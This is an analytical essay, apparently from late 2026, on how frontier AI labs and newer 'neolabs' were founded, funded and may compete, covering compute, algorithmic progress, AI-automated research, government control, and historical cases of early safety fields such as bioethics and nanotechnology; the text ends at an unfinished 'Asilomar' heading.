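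Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Seven people later left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, became its chief executive and president.

The first money again came from investors concerned about AI. Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder shared his concern, also bought a large early stake. After FTX collapsed, its estate sold a holding of roughly 8% for a reported $884 million in 2024, according to the investor newsletter Augment Pulse.

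Amazon and Google then took over much of Anthropic's funding. According to InterCapital, Amazon had invested $8 billion by April 2026 and promised up to $25 billion more. Anthropic had agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, about three times the most Amazon would invest.

In November 2026 Anthropic, whose founders feared that AI could be catastrophic, became the first major developer of frontier models to sell shares to the public. Its stock-market debut was the largest on record, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). SpaceX, whose founder wanted to settle Mars, had set the previous record in June.

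Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the unusual steps its founders took to keep control. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against a stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes.

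Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares. At the offering price and valuation, the seven founders' combined stake is roughly 9% of the company. They have promised to give most of the money away.

Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than its founders do, with 14.7% and 13.7% after the offering, but most of their shares carry no votes, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Investors can still have influence without votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google may tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A company that needs this money has a reason to meet the targets, whatever its founders believe.

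In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission in its prospectus while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays down the danger from AI. He also notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The arrangement does much more to protect the founders from investors than to hold them to the mission.

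### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in late October. The order is changing so quickly that none of the three has a secure lead.

| Company | Began as | First backers | Later backers | Value |
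|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven people from OpenAI (2021) | Tallinn, then FTX | Amazon, Google, public shareholders | About $1.5 trillion (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit (2015) | Musk and other donors | Microsoft and other investors | $852 billion (May 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A London start-up (2010) | Thiel | Google | Part of Google's parent, Alphabet |

OpenAI has since lowered its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic received 55% of business spending on direct access to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share, but OpenAI still led among consumers.

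According to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, whereas Google had about 32,000 when its revenue was similar. Anthropic was small for its revenue, but it had about 90 times as many employees as OpenAI had in July 2017. It was also large by Chandy and Tellis's standard, which counted any firm with more than 2,500 employees as large.

Much of the money goes to the owners of data centers and chips, as Teece's theory of complementary assets predicts. In 2017 Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic alone has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Much of this will serve customers rather than train new models. OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, which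 also owns part of OpenAI, according to calculations in the newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. At the offering price, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were worth over $300 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

### How the views fare

Sorting this history into the four stages gives several different leaders:

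| Stage | Who led in AI |
|---|---|
| Idea | Enthusiasts for the goal of AGI, academics for neural networks |
| First working demonstration | Academics for image recognition (2012), DeepMind under Google for Go (2016), OpenAI with Microsoft's money for a widely useful chatbot (2022) |
| Scaling up | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with capital and data centers from large technology companies |
| Control over use | Mostly the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's management |

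The demonstrations are steps towards AGI, which the developers themselves mostly describe as still to come.

Bainbridge's view fits the first stage well. DeepMind's founders, who set out to build AGI in 2010, had motives that ordinary investors didn't share, and they met their first backer through a social movement with its own conference. OpenAI began as a reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic as a reaction to OpenAI, so the movement contributed to the founding of all three leading developers.

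The difference the believers made is harder to measure. Google had the transformer, the chips and the researchers. It showed a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not offer the public a chatbot until March 2023, almost four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay fits both the replacement effect, since a chatbot might replace Google's very profitable search engine, and a fear that a chatbot's mistakes might hurt Google's reputation. But Google may also have thought the model wasn't good enough yet. Believers could misjudge the technology too. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book writes that DeepMind underestimated the gains from sheer scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

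Sutskever's own theory is a reason to doubt that the believers were essential. He wrote in 2017 that the earliest ideas about neural networks were right and had only needed modern hardware, and that with enough hardware "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". If so, someone else would have found the right algorithms once the chips were good enough. The believers probably made today's systems arrive some years earlier, and they certainly affected which companies own them.

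The record fits Christiano's view of scaling up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected a small team with a decisive idea to soon face rich competitors or become a large team itself, and both happened. No small team of the kind Yudkowsky imagined has yet built superintelligence.

The hand-over view fits DeepMind, which sold itself to Google. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they took money from institutions and became institutions themselves. Both now have an established institution's funds, staff and standing to bring to the next technology, even if their leaders still hold their original beliefs.

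DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic weren't equally visionary when they were founded. DeepMind clearly was, since hardly any ordinary investor would have funded AGI research in 2010. By 2015, when OpenAI was founded, Facebook was offering a researcher more than $1 million a year, so AI had obvious commercial value, but a nonprofit aiming at AGI was still an odd thing to fund. By 2021, when Anthropic was founded, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and large language models clearly worked. Anthropic's founders were unusually concerned with safety, but a conventional investor could already see a reason to back them.

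Control over how AI systems are used is the least settled stage. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, the company's chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. He was back within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to overrule Altman, but it could not enforce its decision when employees and Microsoft wanted him to stay.

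### Why no government built one

Altman borrowed the name of a government program for a private nonprofit, and Brockman expected a government to take it over eventually. In July 2017, Brockman sent Musk a plan with three steps: a nonprofit until the end of that year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, a year later than planned, and has not become a government project.

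Cost alone doesn't explain this. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, very roughly $36 billion in today's money. Anthropic raised more than three times that in November 2026 from its public offering and a private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies. A large state could have paid such sums, but the developers didn't need state money.

The developers of the leading AI systems could rely on private money because unfinished AI is useful. A language model that falls well short of AGI can still write software and answer questions. Each version brought in customers, which made investors willing to pay for the next one. Szilard needed a backer who would pay for his whole project in advance, because a half-built uranium factory produces nothing anyone can buy.

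Timing also made it hard for governments to build the leading systems. When AGI research was cheap, it was too disreputable for most officials to defend spending public money on it. By the time ChatGPT made it respectable, companies already employed many of the best researchers, at salaries a civil service could not match. Brockman noted in 2016 that one researcher was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, when the ordinary pay scale for American federal employees stopped at about $160,000.

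Companies might have built the leading AI systems even under different politics. In July 2017 Musk forwarded his colleagues a report on the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's government has much more power over its companies than America's does, but China's strongest models have also come from companies, such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

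## Who could build the next systems: new laboratories, the present leaders or states

OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a handful of people, and newer laboratories, called neolabs, hope to repeat their rise. Well-known researchers founded these neolabs, which raise money for long-term research before they have much to sell. Veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of them, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026).

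Neolabs are small and committed, and their methods are often less conventional than their financing. But they aren't visionary groups in the way the German rocket society was, because venture capitalists are eager to fund them.

### Six laboratories and their bets

Ilya Sutskever co-founded **Safe Superintelligence (SSI)** in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Daniel Levy, another co-founder, summed up its bet: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." SSI has about 50 employees, according to *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts by FutureSearch, which helped write *AI 2027*. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI. The sum was $5 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). SSI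 said the investment would increase its compute tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

SSI had released no notable models or papers by then. Its total funding is unclear. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts it at more than $7 billion, while FutureSearch puts it at about $8 billion, including Nvidia's money. If the first figure excludes Nvidia's money, the total is about $12 billion.

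Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines, which sells products while it does research. Its first model, Inkling, ranked thirteenth of about 100 on Artificial Analysis's index. From early 2027 Nvidia is to supply the company with at least a gigawatt of computing systems, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

**Reflection AI** makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It grew from about 60 people to 230 in a year. Its first model, Beam 1.0, came out on October 16, 2026, and scored 30 on the same index, when the fifth-best model had 54. Reflection rents computers from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The $4.6 billion it has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent if it spent nothing on anything else.

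David Silver worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs. His company, **Ineffable Intelligence**, relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Silver compares human-written data to a fossil fuel. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round in European history. It has since recruited four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues as "cofounders".

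Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks nobody will build human-level AI on LLMs. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. It raised $1.03 billion in March.

**Discovery Loop.** Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company with several colleagues in August 2026 to work on automating scientific research. They plan to improve their own AI first, using money and computing power from Google, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

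### When they might catch up

FutureSearch asked the same four questions about each laboratory: how much compute it will have and how much money it will have raised by the end of 2028, how many senior people it will hire from the three leading developers by August 2027, and when it will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognized index. An unreleased model counts if reporting and outside experts credibly place it at that level.

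| Laboratory | Raised so far | Median compute, end of 2028 | Median date of first frontier model | 10% to 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $8 billion | 0.29 gigawatts | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | 0.12 gigawatts | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Over $2 billion | 0.9 gigawatts | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
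| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 gigawatts | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | First round still open | 0.21 gigawatts | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | 0.03 gigawatts | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

OpenAI is building towards about ten gigawatts, so even Thinking Machines would have roughly a tenth as much. But the ranges are so wide that the order of the medians means little. The standard for a top-five ranking also keeps changing, and the ranking suits some laboratories better than others. FutureSearch concedes that a success at AMI might barely show up on an index that tests text.

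The chance that at least one neolab succeeds is also higher than the chance for any one of them, so someone can reasonably doubt each neolab and still expect one to matter. FutureSearch gives each of the first five at least a 10% chance of having a frontier model by August 2029. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by then would be at least 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The real figure is probably lower than independence would imply, because the same events, such as a stall in LLM progress, would help or hurt several of them at once.

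### Are their investors betting against superintelligence?

FutureSearch argues that people who fund neolabs must doubt that AI will soon improve itself. If it does, the companies with the best models will extend their lead, and a laboratory that reaches the frontier in 2031 will be too late. On this view, the investment makes sense only if LLMs level off first, and FutureSearch points out that earlier predictions of a plateau were badly wrong.

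An investor can back SSI while thinking it 97% likely that the present leaders will win. SSI's valuation before the Nvidia deal was $32 billion, about 2% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion. If an investor gives SSI a 3% chance of becoming worth as much as Anthropic, and otherwise expects to lose everything, the expected value of the whole company is $45 billion. Buying at $32 billion is then a good bet, before allowing for delay and for dilution by new shares.

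Some investors are also betting directly on AI that improves itself. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, another neolab, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it, and Discovery Loop has a similar plan. These investors may be wrong that a newcomer can win the race to build such systems, but they clearly aren't betting against the race taking place.

Sutskever gave a different answer in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies knew that more data and more chips would bring better results and so had little reason to try anything else. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, and concluded that the field had returned to an age of research, now with bigger computers.

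His main evidence was that LLMs generalize much worse than people. They do very well on hard tests but make elementary mistakes, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He also argued that showing a good idea works takes only moderate compute. AlexNet used two graphics cards, and the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64. Large companies spend much of their compute on serving customers, so SSI's disadvantage is smaller in research compute than in total compute.

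Sutskever held a very different view in 2017, when he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Events since the interview have given his newer view little support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of software tasks models can complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, and that the pace has quickened. By August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI said its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. LLMs may still level off before superintelligence, but they hadn't done so a year after the interview. SSI now wants far more compute too, although Sutskever would say that it first found something worth scaling.

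### Better algorithms or more chips

An algorithm that halves the operations needed to train a model lets a developer train it in the same time with half as many chips. Ho and colleagues estimate these gains at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

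At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. This makes any fixed level of ability cheap quite soon. It doesn't bring a small group level with the leaders, who use the better algorithms as well. If a follower's compute stays constant and it learns every new method immediately, it trails by

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln 6

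A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 1.3 years, and one with a hundredth would take about 2.6 years. To overtake the leader, a smaller laboratory needs an advantage the leader lacks. A secret algorithm ten times as efficient would make up for having a tenth of the compute, and SSI, Ineffable and AMI hope to find something like this.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that seem to support the case for small groups. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

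A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. An Nvidia H100, a widely used older chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical speed, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, at a rent of $2 each. Reflection pays slightly more than $140 million every month. Most of the neolabs could therefore pay for a training run on this scale if they knew what to run.

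Working out what to run is the expensive part, because a laboratory has to try many ideas that fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a similar assumption, that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. If that is right, dividing progress into an algorithmic share and a compute share understates how much chips matter.

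Other figures from Kaplan's essay show how much a company can know that outsiders don't. Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, so a competitor can't copy it by building a larger model.

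Some algorithms also work better at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the designs it replaced grew as models got bigger, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design saves only 10% in a small training run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A poor laboratory would gain little from such an idea and might abandon it after a disappointing test. This is a serious problem for Sutskever's argument, because the ideas that can be proven on 64 chips may be only some of the ideas that matter.

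### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models offer a rough test of how quickly others catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best ones available on December 3, 2026, and looked up when a public proprietary model had first matched their scores. This had happened 93 days earlier for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

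Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Raschka also notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

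Three months is a short lead, but it isn't evidence that small groups can get ahead, because Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. The models from Reflection and Thinking Machines were much further behind, despite the founders' reputations. A follower also benefits from knowing what is possible. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

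The think tank CNAS anticipated this pattern, expecting rising costs to leave a few companies at the frontier while the capabilities they had already achieved spread quickly. Better algorithms help small groups most when they are reproducing what others have already done.

### If AI does the research

The leaders' advantage might grow if AI takes over research. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. In a standard exercise in speeding up a small training program, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. By April 2026, a Claude model was making it about 52 times as fast.

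The evaluation group METR examined how much this speeds up the company as a whole. AP (2026) reported that, according to METR's analysis, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

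METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is under half, because Anthropic would also have bought more chips to test its researchers' extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, ten times the labor with the same chips gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress.

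The formula also suggests that automation would help a small laboratory like SSI by making a large staff unnecessary, but would make its shortage of chips a greater disadvantage. Between two laboratories with equally good staffs of the same size, the one with ten times the compute does research 2.8 times as fast. If AI does the labor, more compute also provides more labor, and the advantage rises to tenfold.

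A neolab can rent the leaders' models, so it could still use automated researchers. But it would have to pay its competitors for them and wouldn't get their unreleased models.

The best hope for newcomers is that good judgment about which problems to work on stays scarce. Anthropic reports that Claude still lags well behind people at this. In one project, Claude agents almost solved a problem in AI safety using $18,000 of compute, after two researchers had got less than a quarter of the way in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The low cost is encouraging for small laboratories, although the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

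How far the leaders could get also depends on whether self-improvement feeds itself or runs down. Davidson describes a common way of estimating this:

r = growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research inputs

If r is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating with the same chips, and the first company to automate research could become impossible to catch. If r is less than 1, progress slows again and others have time to catch up.

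Estimates of r may be too high, because companies have tested new algorithms with more compute than before. In Davidson's illustration, a year's new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient when a company tests them with three times the compute, but only 2.5 times as efficient with the old amount. He guesses that the bias is small and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

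### The prediction of a government project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take over AI development from companies. He expected spending on AI to grow about a hundredfold and produce systems that could do any intellectual work, which would decide military competition with China. He thought that sometime between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed. He called this "The Project" and compared it to the Manhattan Project.

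Critics objected that his premises would apply equally well to electricity. Armies can't fight without it, but no state built a secret project to develop it. Governments usually buy most of what they need for weapons from ordinary industry and keep only the last few steps secret. Foreign engineers may understand the jet engines, steel and computing that a bomber depends on, but they can't build the bomber without its designs. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their production.

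Defenders of Aschenbrenner's view replied that AI has a bottleneck that electricity lacks. Advanced AI needs enormous clusters of chips that few countries can make, much as a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium. A finished model is also a file that a spy could copy, so a state that feared China would want to guard it closely.

Another disagreement is over whether governments would act in time. Officials may act only once an AI can plainly do most jobs. If the same AI can also do AI research, they may be too late, because many companies will already have the chips and methods to build their own. But if AI research needs a hundred times more compute than ordinary work, governments would have several years to bring the large clusters under control.

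Aschenbrenner's window has only just opened, so his prediction could still come true. Governments have so far mostly acted as customers, investors and regulators.

### Building a system and controlling one

A state that wants to build a leading AI system needs researchers, chips and money, while one that only wants to control such a system needs power over something the developer needs, such as permission to sell or access to chips. In 2026, governments did much more to control these systems than to build them.

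States' own building projects are modest. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The European Union plans to build seven large computing centers for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Anthropic alone has committed more than ten times that amount to future leases.

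Britain instead invested through its Sovereign AI fund, which bought part of Ineffable alongside Nvidia, Google and the investment firm Sequoia. The stake gives the government a share of any profit, but a minority shareholder can't usually tell a company what to build.

The United States has used its power as a customer against Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Pentagon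 could punish Anthropic without owning any of it, but the company still went public successfully two months later. Anthropic has many other customers, so losing one was a much weaker threat to it than to von Braun, who had only one.

Governments can also decide what reaches the market. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. Since August, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The Commission can use these powers to keep a model from European customers, but not to run American laboratories.

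States can control AI development more directly through chips. Barnett (2025) describes computing resources as central to governing AI, since states can require developers to report large training runs and can deny chips to rivals. This control weakens as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for training. A day after Kaplan's essay appeared, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another forum user replied that Kaplan's figure covered most Claude models but might exclude the strongest. That user guessed that matching the first version of Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the newest methods, and that matching later versions would take more.

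The choice between states and companies may therefore be less sharp than Aschenbrenner suggested. A government could let companies build the systems and still decide who may use them, as long as the developers depend on chips and markets that it controls.

### An ecosystem instead of one builder

Another possibility, drawn from the comparison with electricity, is that no single organization will build AGI. On this view, useful intelligence comes from combining models with tools, data and knowledge of a particular business, and thousands of firms supply the parts. Hanson made much the same argument about Engelbart's tools.

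One of Aschenbrenner's own examples supports the idea that a start-up could add much of the value without training a frontier model. On a test of real software repairs, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems. Devin, a start-up's product that gave a model tools for planning and checking its work, solved 14% to 23%. Discovery Loop may work similarly, since FutureSearch expects it mainly to organize other companies' models into an automated research system.

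Chips are spread widely too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. But Epoch thinks the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

Anthropic reports that models have since come close to perfect scores on the software test, and the leading developers now sell coding agents of their own. An ecosystem can shrink this way because a start-up that makes up for a model's weakness loses its advantage when the next model no longer has it. Firms that own something a better model can't replace, such as private data or a factory, are safer.

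Many thousands of companies may build on language models, but if most of them rent from the same three developers, those three set the prices and decide which uses are permitted. Open-weight models limit that power, because customers who dislike the terms can switch to a model that is a few months behind the leading ones. That may be good enough for most work, but the lag would put a company at a disadvantage if it were trying to automate AI research faster than its rivals.

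## When being early and committed helps safety

The first people to work on a technology are sometimes also the first to worry about it. Szilard tried to keep fission research from Germany before any government had a serious bomb program, and several people who now run AI companies were discussing the dangers of AI when most researchers found the subject embarrassing. Starting early can put them in a position to make the technology safer, but it can also make the technology arrive sooner or leave them with no influence when it arrives.

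### How an early start can help or hurt

A young field has few people and little money, so a small group can decide which questions the field studies. The group also trains the first students, who become the experts that governments later consult. It can write safety rules while hardly anyone stands to lose money from them. If it goes on to run a leading laboratory, it can follow those rules itself and show competitors that they are practical.

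American bioethics became influential without a laboratory. Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, published by the charity Open Philanthropy, describes how this happened. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over experiments on patients raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up full time, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other early funders. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready to advise them.

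In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and they taught it from books by bioethicists. Robert Baker, whose history of the field Muehlhauser quotes, thinks this happened because American doctors had left the subject to individual conscience. Bioethicists had much less influence in Europe, where medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. A small group caused much of the American change, though people still argue about whether it was good for medicine.

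Early commitment can also increase the danger. Someone who warns that a machine would be enormously powerful is also telling generals and investors that it is worth having, as Szilard did when he alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. A new laboratory gives its competitors another reason to hurry. Loud warnings may annoy the established scientists whose help a small group needs. Once the group has a business, its reputation for caution can reassure customers and regulators long after it has stopped being cautious.

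### Hanson's argument for waiting

Robin Hanson thinks most early effort is wasted. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he asked his listeners to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He said they couldn't have done anything useful, and that founding an academic field to study these problems would have been silly. He thinks a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it.

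People who wait know more about the problem and have more to spend on it. At a hypothetical return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $3.4 million in 25 years, so a dollar spent on safety today has to do about 3.4 times as much good as a dollar spent then. Hanson also argued that useful safety work usually needs a concrete design. Engineers with a detailed design for a nuclear plant can ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, but they can't do this for a plant that exists only as a general idea.

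Hanson accepted one exception in principle. If a dangerous technology will arrive suddenly and in finished form, people can't wait to learn from small accidents. If it is equally likely to arrive in any year and the average wait is two centuries, the chance that it arrives next year is 0.5%, which Hanson agreed was high enough to justify acting now. Yudkowsky argued for an early start on these grounds. Hanson instead expected AI to advance through many small improvements, so that people would see roughly how far they had to go and would meet its problems on a small scale first.

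Hanson wanted a few people to know enough about even a distant danger to notice when the time had come. He thought a dozen might be enough and 100 would probably be plenty. He was more worried about the enthusiasts around them. A hundred experts can calmly say that a pipe might burst, but 100,000 fans will say that it is about to, and the public will stop listening when it doesn't. He compared the fans to people who have been saying for 50 years that now is the time to colonize space.

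Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but seven years later the chief scientists of leading laboratories were warning that they might be close to automating AI research. He argued that a field should start shortly before people need it. By that rule, anyone who began training AI safety researchers in 2015 had the timing about right.

His general argument holds up better. It is strong against detailed plans for machines that nobody has designed. Yudkowsky's circle prepared for a compact program that might run on a home computer, but language models in giant data centers came first. The argument is much weaker against training researchers, because they can change their work when the technology turns out differently.

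### Nanotechnology and cryonics

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which predicted "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything by bonding atoms precisely. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as gray goo. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare society for the technology. Around 2000 Foresight drafted safety guidelines, including a rule that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. An early group can help safety by setting norms before large sums of money arrive, and Drexler's circle did so.

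President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in 2003 President Bush signed a law that authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The initiative's organizers largely excluded Drexler and supported more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which also came to be called nanotechnology. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler noted that "nanotechnology" now often means research substantially unrelated to his proposals. Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, took part in that conversation.

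To look for an explanation, Muehlhauser compared Drexler's field with cryonics, the practice of preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Only about 250 people had been preserved this way between the 1960s and 2017. Advocates of both ideas wrote for the public and courted the press before they had done much technical work. The attention irritated chemists and cryobiologists (who study life at low temperatures) because they thought their own research deserved it more. Some also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought the newcomers a lot of money. The advocates, in turn, were dismissive of these established fields, although they needed to recruit from them.

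The established scientists responded by keeping the newcomers out. A cryonicist's history, which may be biased, says that cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and changed a professional society's bylaws to bar them from joining. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels and urged California's regulator of funeral directors to shut cryonicists down.

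Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who argued that assemblers were impossible and accused Drexler and his allies of scaring children. Drexler says that Smalley and others criticized an idea he had never proposed, a device that could make anything. He had used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading in *Engines of Creation*, though the text said that assemblers couldn't build everything. By the time his much more careful technical book, *Nanosystems*, came out six years later, many chemists knew him for the earlier, popular book.

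Muehlhauser stresses that he is very uncertain about this. Both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. That explanation is hard to dismiss, since a working assembler would have settled the doubts, and Snodin and Kinniment found that the field still had no prototype assembler in 2020. Either way, when the government began to spend money, the people who had thought longest about the dangers had almost no say in how it was spent.

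The early warning also seems to have been about the wrong danger. Drexler later said that gray goo had nothing to do with the factory-style machines he had in mind, and that anything dangerous would have to be made on purpose. Hanson would expect this when people think about safety before a design exists.

### Asilomar

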